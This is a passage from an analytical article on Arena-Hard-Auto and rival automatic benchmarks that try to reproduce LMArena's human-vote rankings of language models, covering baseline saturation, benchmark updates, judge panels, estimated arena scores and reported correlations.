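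LMArena considers the 43 points legitimate. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to the simulation, part of a benchmark's job is to help developers choose their best model. But a company that tries 50 versions has a large advantage over one that tries only one, since 26 points separated first place from tenth in November 2026. If the chosen version wins because of its tone, for example, Arena-Hard-Auto can predict the gain only if its judge rewards that tone as much as voters do.

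The arena has since changed some of its rules. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 states that all developers may test several versions before release. The leaderboard now marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until a model has enough new votes. LMArena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' two main proposals, a limit of perhaps three private versions at a time and a ban on withdrawing scores. It still shares conversation data with developers who test unreleased models, so those who test more receive more data.

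### When most answers beat the baseline

A benchmark can become worse at separating strong models even if nobody trains towards it, because the same difference in strength produces a smaller difference in score as scores approach 100. GPT-4-Turbo led the first v0.1 leaderboard with 82.6, and by November 2024 o1-mini had reached 92.0 without style control.

If a model beats the baseline with probability p, the information one comparison gives about its strength is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5. The table shows how much a 26-point arena lead changes the score at different score levels, and how many prompts it takes to measure that lead with the same certainty. The figures don't account for ties or the extra weight given to strong verdicts.

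| Score of the weaker model | Added by a 26-point lead | Prompts needed, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 82.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 92.0 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 95.0 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

When a model scores 92, the 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 prompts would against an equal opponent. Information is lost because the baseline is too weak for that model, just as it is lost with o3 because o3 is too strong a baseline.

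A stronger baseline restores the lost precision for a while. For hard prompts, v2.0 switched its baseline to o3-mini, which suited the leading models of early 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and many other models added to the live site since then. o3-mini is presumably a weak opponent for these. The v2.0 judges are old too, and a judge that can't solve a problem may miss the mistakes in a nearly correct solution.

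### Two versions in two and a half years

In its launch post, LMSYS told readers to expect "frequent new benchmarks". In the abstract of the 2025 conference paper, Li and colleagues still describe BenchBuilder as a way to update benchmarks continuously without human involvement. They released v0.1 in April 2024 and v2.0 about a year later, and there is no sign of a third version.

In May 2026, LMArena's collection page on Hugging Face still showed no update since spring 2025. Arena's changelog lists no new version between August 2025 and 26 October 2026, but this is weaker evidence because the changelog mainly covers the live leaderboards.

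Scores from a new version of the benchmark aren't comparable with the old ones, so the developers have to run every listed model again and check the new ranking against the arena. The cost of annotating new prompts is unlikely to be the reason they hold off on a new version.

The operators have meanwhile put more work into live rankings for difficult prompts. In November 2025 they introduced Arena Expert, a category with 5.5% of the arena's prompts, whereas Hard Prompts contains about a third. New votes keep a live category up to date, but developers can't get a result from it within hours.

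The dataset of official scores last changed on 1 May 2025, so it doesn't cover models released after that date. Scores for newer models have to come from whoever runs the benchmark, with whichever judge they choose. Descriptions of v0.1 and v2 have also become mixed up. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, credits v2 with the 98.6% correlation from the v0.1 test on its *Arena-Hard v2* page.

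Researchers still use the benchmark, and Yorke ran v2.0 as recently as October 2026. It is unclear whether the leading laboratories still report it when they release new models.

Developers can build their own benchmark without waiting for a new official version, because BenchBuilder's code is public. A company with its own user traffic can use it to build a private set of prompts that no outside model has been trained on. Nobody else could compare their scores with the company's results, but the company could still use them to choose between two checkpoints.

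## Other automatic benchmarks with the same aim

Several other benchmarks try to reproduce the arena's ranking without human voters. Arena-Lite replaces the fixed baseline with a tournament, and AlignEval scores models by how well they judge. Others use different prompts, do without a judge's preferences, share the judging among many models, or estimate arena scores directly. Most of their developers report correlations with the arena between 0.87 and 0.99. MixEval's reported correlation was 0.96, but Liu and colleagues later measured 0.82.

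### Real conversations and a checklist for each task

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built WildBench to cover a wider range of requests than Arena-Hard-Auto, where they classify over 57% of the prompts as coding or debugging. WildBench's 1,024 tasks come from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations on which Li and colleagues also tested BenchBuilder.

The team first removed toxic, non-English and near-duplicate requests and conversations of more than five turns, and kept only one conversation per device. GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus then rated each task's difficulty on a five-point scale. The team dropped a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. It then drew 1,500 of the remaining tasks, with roughly the same mix of subjects as WildChat, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

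This rule allows hard requests that would probably fail BenchBuilder's seven criteria. One task asks for a poetic essay of more than 1,200 words on the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history. WildBench also keeps earlier turns of a conversation, so its prompts average 3,402 characters, compared with 406 for Arena-Hard-Auto.

GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of five to ten questions for the judge on each task, and people reviewed the checklists. For the G20 essay, the judge has to check the length, style, data and historical references. Arena-Hard-Auto's judge instead applies the same general criteria to every prompt. A checklist makes it harder for the judge to overlook an explicit request, but it may leave out things that voters care about and the user never mentioned.

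WildBench has two scores, both with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. For WB-Reward, the judge compares the model's answers with those of three baselines, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B. A strong win counts as 1, a slight win as 0.5, a tie as 0, a slight loss as -0.5 and a strong loss as -1. For WB-Score, the judge rates each answer on its own from 1 to 10, which takes 1,024 judgments per model instead of the 3,072 needed for WB-Reward.

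Three baselines of different strengths can separate a wider range of models than a single baseline can, but leading models presumably now beat all three on most tasks.

WB-Reward also has a correction for length. If the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one, a slight win becomes a tie. Users can choose K, and the rule needs no regression. But the rule can penalise a model even when the judge has no bias towards length. Suppose a model's answers are always more than K characters longer than the baseline's, and the judge gives it 30% slight wins, 30% slight losses and 40% ties. Its reward without the rule is 0. With the rule, the slight wins become ties while the slight losses remain, so the reward falls to −0.15.

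For top-ranking models, Lin and colleagues report Pearson correlations with the arena's ratings of 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score. In the same comparison, Arena-Hard-Auto reached 0.91 and length-controlled AlpacaEval reached 0.89. The small gap between the two WildBench scores suggests that scoring answers one at a time only slightly reduces agreement with the arena. Liu and colleagues later used WildBench's prompts to study how writing and judging ability are related, but did not compare its ranking with the arena's.

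### Questions with known answers

Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *MixEval*, avoid a judge's preferences altogether. They look for existing test questions that resemble what people ask online, and grade the answers against a key. The method has four steps:

1. A version of Vicuna-33B, trained for the task, searches Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for text that looks like a user's query. It found about two million.
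2. GPT-4 Turbo removes text that isn't a query and queries that involve images or other media.
3. An embedding model compares each remaining query with the questions in a pool of existing tests, which includes MMLU and tests of mathematics, coding and common sense.
4. The most similar test question, which already has an answer key, takes the query's place.

A web query about why leaves turn red, for example, might lead to a multiple-choice question about chlorophyll. The benchmark therefore copies the topics of web queries but not the tasks. A request for help with a difficult letter has no close counterpart in a pool of questions with short, fixed answers.

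MixEval has 4,000 questions, and MixEval-Hard is a harder subset of 1,000. Some answers are free text, so a language model checks whether they match the answer key, which is much simpler than choosing the better of two essays. Liu and colleagues put the cost at about 10 cents per model. The questions are also easy to replace. When Ni and colleagues repeated the matching with new web queries, 85% of the questions were new, but a model's score varied with a standard deviation of only 0.36 points out of 100.

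MixEval reports that ten of 13 existing tests covering general subjects had a correlation above 0.5 with the arena, compared with one of eight tests on a single subject, which supports the idea that breadth matters. It also reports that arena prompts are more technical than web queries, and that Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts are even more technical. If web queries represent people's needs better than arena prompts do, a benchmark that copies web queries should rank some models differently from the arena. Yet the paper's main evidence for its benchmark is how closely it matches the arena, with correlations of 0.93 for the full set and 0.96 for MixEval-Hard.

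Liu and colleagues tested MixEval-Hard on 23 models in April 2025. Its Spearman correlation with the style-controlled arena ranking was 0.816, compared with 0.905 for Arena-Hard-Auto. The table uses the team's published scores to show where MixEval-Hard makes its extra errors. It splits the models into the ten that voters rank highest and the other 13, and counts the pairs that each benchmark puts in the wrong order.

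| Pairs | Number | Arena-Hard-Auto, plain | MixEval-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model from each group | 130 | 2 | 17 |
| Both from the lower 13 | 78 | 12 | 17 |
| Both from the top ten | 44 | 15 | 14 |
| All pairs | 252 | 29 | 48 |

Among the top ten, MixEval-Hard does about as well as Arena-Hard-Auto and costs much less to run. It does much worse at separating the two groups, which is the easier task. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3-70B account for 11 of its 17 errors there. Llama-3.1-70B has the same MixEval-Hard score as GPT-4o, although voters rank them 56th and 17th, respectively. Voters place GPT-4o-mini in a tie for sixth among the 23 models, but it comes 13th on MixEval-Hard. Voters evidently reward other things besides knowledge and reasoning.

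### Panels of models as judges

A panel of judges from several companies should reduce the effect of any one judge's bias. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel, and it also has a language model write the questions and has the tested models debate each other.

The question-writing model covers eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and role-play. Each debate has three rounds. In the first, model A answers the question, model B criticises the answer and asks a follow-up question, and A replies. They swap roles in the second round, and in the third each criticises and questions the other. A length limit on both models' responses reduces the advantage of long answers.

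The judges are the five highest-ranked models at that point, excluding the two debaters and models from the same families. Each judge reads the whole debate and gives a verdict, then reads the others' verdicts and may change its own. The majority of these final verdicts determines the result.

Debates can reveal weaknesses that don't show in a single answer. When Zhao and colleagues asked how many ways the letters of "LETTER" can be arranged, Yi-34B answered wrongly. Claude 3 Haiku identified two mistakes in the answer and then asked about "BANANA", and Yi repeated one of them. But arena voters don't see models criticize each other's answers, so a model that argues well could rank higher in a debate benchmark than in the arena.

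To limit the number of debates, each model debates only a few opponents of similar strength, 40 times each. Adding a tenth model to a list of nine requires four opponents and 160 debates. Five judges each give two verdicts per debate, for a total of 1,600 judge calls, and each call has to include the full debate.

On nine models, Auto-Arena's Spearman correlation with the English arena ranking was 91.67%. It fell to 86.67% without debates and to 88.33% without discussion among the judges. These drops are weak evidence that either part helps, because they correspond to small changes in the ranking. With nine models and no ties, Spearman's correlation equals 1 − S/120, where S is the sum of the squared rank differences, so the three results correspond to S values of 10, 16 and 14. Swapping two neighbours adds 2 to S, so removing the debates was equivalent to three such swaps and removing the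 discussions to two.

Discussion also raised the rate at which two judges agree from 53% to 64%, close to the 67% for human judges on MT-Bench. Judges who have read one another's reasons would probably agree more even if their verdicts had not improved.

The comparison with Arena-Hard-Auto is even less certain. Zhao and colleagues report 85.71% for it on the same nine models, but no ranking of nine models without ties can produce that value. A ranking of seven or eight models can, so the two benchmarks were probably not tested on the same models.

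After the Auto-Arena paper added six newer models, Auto-Arena scored 92.14% and Arena-Hard-Auto 45.36%. The second figure implies a typical error of 4.5 places per model, which is hard to reconcile with other data. Luo and colleagues list an Arena-Hard-Auto score and an arena score for six of the 15 models, and the two rankings of those six differ only by two swaps of neighbours. The Auto-Arena paper also lists Arena-Hard-Auto as having 1,000 prompts, twice the real number, so there may be a mistake in its data.

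Other systems make every tested model a judge. *Decentralized Arena* (2025) has the models evaluate one another and aims to cover many models and narrow subjects. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar system that the company eZecute developed. In each round, one model writes a task and all the models rate it. If the ratings are high enough, every model answers the task and then marks every answer, including its own.

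A model's final score is a weighted average of these marks. All judges start with equal weights, and after each round a judge's weight becomes proportional to its own average score so far. A judge with an average score of 4 therefore has a third more weight than one with an average of 3.

The formula gives a model more influence as a judge based on how well it answers, although Loi and colleagues describe this as giving more influence to reliable judges. It relies on the link Liu and colleagues found between answering well and judging well.

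The paper's own experiment compares AutoBench with knowledge tests instead of human votes. Across 12 open-weight models, AutoBench ordered 12 of the 66 pairs differently from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With the small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b as the only judge, 18 pairs differed. The gap was smaller on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where 16 pairs differed with AutoBench and 18 with the single judge. The 86.85% correlation with the arena comes from an earlier run of 33 models by the developers.

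Loi and colleagues acknowledge that such a system can become an echo chamber, in which models reward one another for weaknesses they share. Giving more weight to models the panel already rates highly could strengthen this effect.

### Estimating arena scores directly

An Arena-Hard-Auto score is a win rate against one baseline, so it does not estimate how many arena points a model would have. Two projects instead imitate the arena's calculation by collecting battles between many pairs of models and fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to the results.

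The first is WizardArena, which Luo and colleagues built alongside their training method. It has 2,000 prompts, some with several turns. Half come from 500 topic clusters, two from each. The other half are the 1,000 that GPT-4-Turbo rated hardest out of 10,000. Llama-3-70B scores both answers in each battle from 1 to 10, once in each order, and the higher score wins. Each pair of models competes on every prompt, so 32 models produce 992,000 battles. Generating and judging the answers takes nine days on 16 GPUs.

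For the 23 models with a live score, WizardArena's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 99.23% with the English arena ranking of June 2024, and only five pairs of models were in the wrong order. The paper's headline figure of 98.79% averages this correlation with confidence agreement and separability. In the test by Li and colleagues, the same judge reached only 70.5% on Arena-Hard-Auto. WizardArena has four times as many prompts, compares all pairs of models, and covers models from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, a wide range that makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The two results don't show which of these differences matters most.

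WizardArena's scores are much less accurate than its ranking. GPT-4o leads Mistral-7B by 257 points in the live arena but by 501 in WizardArena, which correspond to expected win rates of 81% and 95%. Across the 23 models, WizardArena's scores differ from the live ones by an average of 101 points. A judge that picks the better model more consistently than voters do will widen the gaps between scores like this, even if it ranks every model correctly.

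Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, try to correct the scale. JudgeArena is open-source software that runs Arena-Hard-Auto, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench with any judge. It can also estimate an arena score for a model that has never been in the arena, by combining existing human votes with new judgments:

1. The software draws 1,000 battles at random from LMArena-140K, a public set of arena votes on recent strong models.
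2. The new model answers the prompts from those battles.
3. A judge compares each new answer with an arena model's answer and marks both from 0 to 10.
4. A formula turns the two marks into a probability that the new model's answer is better.
5. The software fits Bradley-Terry ratings to the human votes and the new probabilities together. The votes determine how strong the opponents are, and the judgments place the new model among them.

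If the new model's answer gets mark s and the opponent's gets mark t, the formula in the fourth step is

P(new model's answer is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s − t)))

A result of 10 to 9 gives 0.57, and 10 to 1 gives 0.94. A narrow win therefore counts for little more than a tie. Suppose the new model gets the higher mark in 600 of 1,000 battles against a single opponent, and the difference between the marks is always the same size:

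| Difference between the marks | Probability for the answer with the higher mark | Estimated lead, in arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 37 |
| Any, if each battle counts as a full win or loss | 1 | 70 |

The number 0.3 controls the width of the scale. A judge that uses only marks from 7 to 9 would need a larger value than one that uses the whole range. The formula also limits how far apart two models can be. A model that loses every battle 10 to 0, the largest possible difference, comes out only 521 points below its opponents.

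To measure the error, Lushtaku and colleagues had the judge decide 2,000 real arena battles among 20 models. Ratings computed from the judge's probabilities differed from those based on human votes by an average of 54 points per model. Counting each battle as a full win or loss produced a clearly larger error.

An error of 54 points is too large for ranking leading models, whose arena scores are much closer together. Some of it is sampling error, since with 100 to 200 battles per model, a rating has a standard error of 25 to 35 points even if the judge is perfect. The 54 points come from a test in which the judge replaced all the voters, so they don't directly measure the error of the combined method. That error may be smaller, because the combined method rates a new model using 1,000 judged battles and takes its opponents' strengths from human votes.

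The default judge is Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight Google model that remains usable even if Google stops offering it. It costs 25 cents per 1,000 judgments, compared with about $20 for the 1,000 judgments in a run of Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1.

Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges on 100 English prompts and the 20 models with the most battles in LMArena-140K. Kappa measures agreement with individual voters, and Spearman's correlation compares the rankings:

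| Judge and instructions | Kappa | Spearman | 95% interval for Spearman | Cost per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, JudgeArena's | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.91 | $0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, JudgeArena's | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.47 to 0.92 | $0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, JudgeArena's | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.37 to 0.91 | $0.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash, Arena-Hard-Auto's | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.41 to 0.93 | $1.14 |

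The intervals for Spearman's correlation are far too wide to pick the best judge. With the same judge, Arena-Hard-Auto's longer instructions more than doubled the cost without a measurable gain. All the kappa values are low, but people also disagree a lot. When the researchers judged 200 prompts in English and French themselves, their agreement with the voters was only 0.2. They say the automatic judges did better, although none of the listed values exceeds 0.17.

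These correlations are also lower than in most earlier tests. Lushtaku and colleagues attribute this to choosing stronger and more closely matched models.

In a case study with eight small models, the estimated arena scores ranged from 357 for EuroLLM-1.7B to 1103 for Qwen3.5-9B. The method separated EuroLLM-9B (499) from Tiny-Aya-Global (600). Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0 scored them 1% and 2%, with overlapping intervals, because its baseline is too strong for models of this size. The older v0.1 separated the two easily. The estimated scores depend on a reference model with a fixed rating, so they aren't directly comparable with scores on the public leaderboard. The judge also compared each pair in only one order, so any position bias is uncorrected.

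### Other languages, images and code

Arena-Hard-Auto tests only English text. m-Arena-Hard uses automatic translations of Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts into 23 languages. Its first version has 500 prompts per language and compares models against Aya Expanse 8B. The second version has 498 prompts per language, and JudgeArena uses Gemini 2.5 Flash as the baseline for it. Both versions originally used GPT-4o as the judge.

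Translation gives every language prompts of similar difficulty, but English-speaking visitors wrote the originals, and people who write to the arena in Polish or Arabic may want different things. The French government runs an arena called compar:IA, and JudgeArena includes votes from that arena as a source of human preferences in French and other languages.

Lushtaku and colleagues compare judges with voters in many languages, but they do not report a correlation between m-Arena-Hard and a human ranking. For three of the languages, they could not rule out that the judge agreed with voters only by chance. JudgeArena, which supports 33 languages, excludes these three by default. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the prompt made little difference in Arabic, Polish, Ukrainian and Chinese. Most scores moved by no more than one or two points, and the top three models stayed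 in the same order.

A bigger problem is that the baseline is too strong for small models. In Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian, seven of the eight scored 6% or less against Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a developer of small models would need a weaker baseline.

In *VisionArena*, Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024) apply the approach to models that answer questions about images. They collected 230,000 arena conversations between users and 45 models, 30,000 of which include a vote between two anonymous models. They used these conversations to build VisionArena-Bench, an automatic benchmark of 500 user prompts meant to approximate the live ranking of these models.

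Training on such conversations may raise scores here too. Chou and colleagues trained one copy of a base model on their arena conversations and another on an older dataset, LLaVA-Instruct. The first copy scored 17 points higher on MMMU, a test with known answers, and 46 points higher on WildVision, another benchmark that draws on users' conversations. Unlike the text model in Singh and colleagues' experiment, this one also improved on questions with known answers, so it learned more than how to please voters or a judge.

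*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) runs the generated code to obtain more reliable human preferences, because two programs can look equally convincing to a reader even when only one works. An automatic version also needs to run the programs, or its judge will have less evidence than the voters. For example, running the code would have exposed GPT-4.1's wrong verdict on the competitive-programming prompt in Yorke's tests.

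### The reported correlations side by side

The figures in this table come from different models, years and versions of the arena's ranking, so they are not a ranking of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Source of prompts | Judge | Comparison | Reported correlation with the arena | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto v0.1 | hard English arena prompts | GPT-4-Turbo | one baseline | 0.93 (Spearman), 20 models | 2024 |
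| WildBench, WB-Reward | WildChat | GPT-4-Turbo with checklists | three baselines | 0.98 (Pearson), top-ranking models | 2024 |
| WildBench, WB-Score | WildChat | GPT-4-Turbo with checklists | none, each answer marked alone | 0.95 (Pearson), top-ranking models | 2024 |
| MixEval-Hard | existing tests, matched to web queries | answer key | none | 0.96; later 0.82 (Spearman), 23 models | 2024; 2025 |
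| WizardArena | topic clusters and hard prompts | Llama-3-70B | all pairs | 0.99 (Spearman), 23 models | 2024 |
| Auto-Arena | written by a model | five models | debates between similar models | 0.92 (Spearman), 15 models | 2025 |
| AutoBench | written by the tested models | all tested models | none, every model marks every answer | 0.87, 33 models | 2025 |
| JudgeArena | arena battles | Gemma-4-31B | many opponents | 0.72 (Spearman), 20 models | 2026 |

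JudgeArena, which was tested on closely matched models, has the lowest correlation in the table. WizardArena has the highest, on models of very unequal strength, but its estimated scores are further from the live scores than JudgeArena's are.

The results for Arena-Hard-Auto show how much a correlation depends on who measures it and how. Li and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.93 with the arena's general English ranking, Luo and colleagues 0.90, and Zhao and colleagues first 0.86 and then 0.45. WildBench, MixEval, WizardArena and Auto-Arena each came first in the paper that introduced it. A comparison is more convincing when the researchers' own benchmark doesn't come first, as in the test by Liu and colleagues, where their benchmark, AlignEval, had a lower correlation than Arena-Hard-Auto when used on its own.
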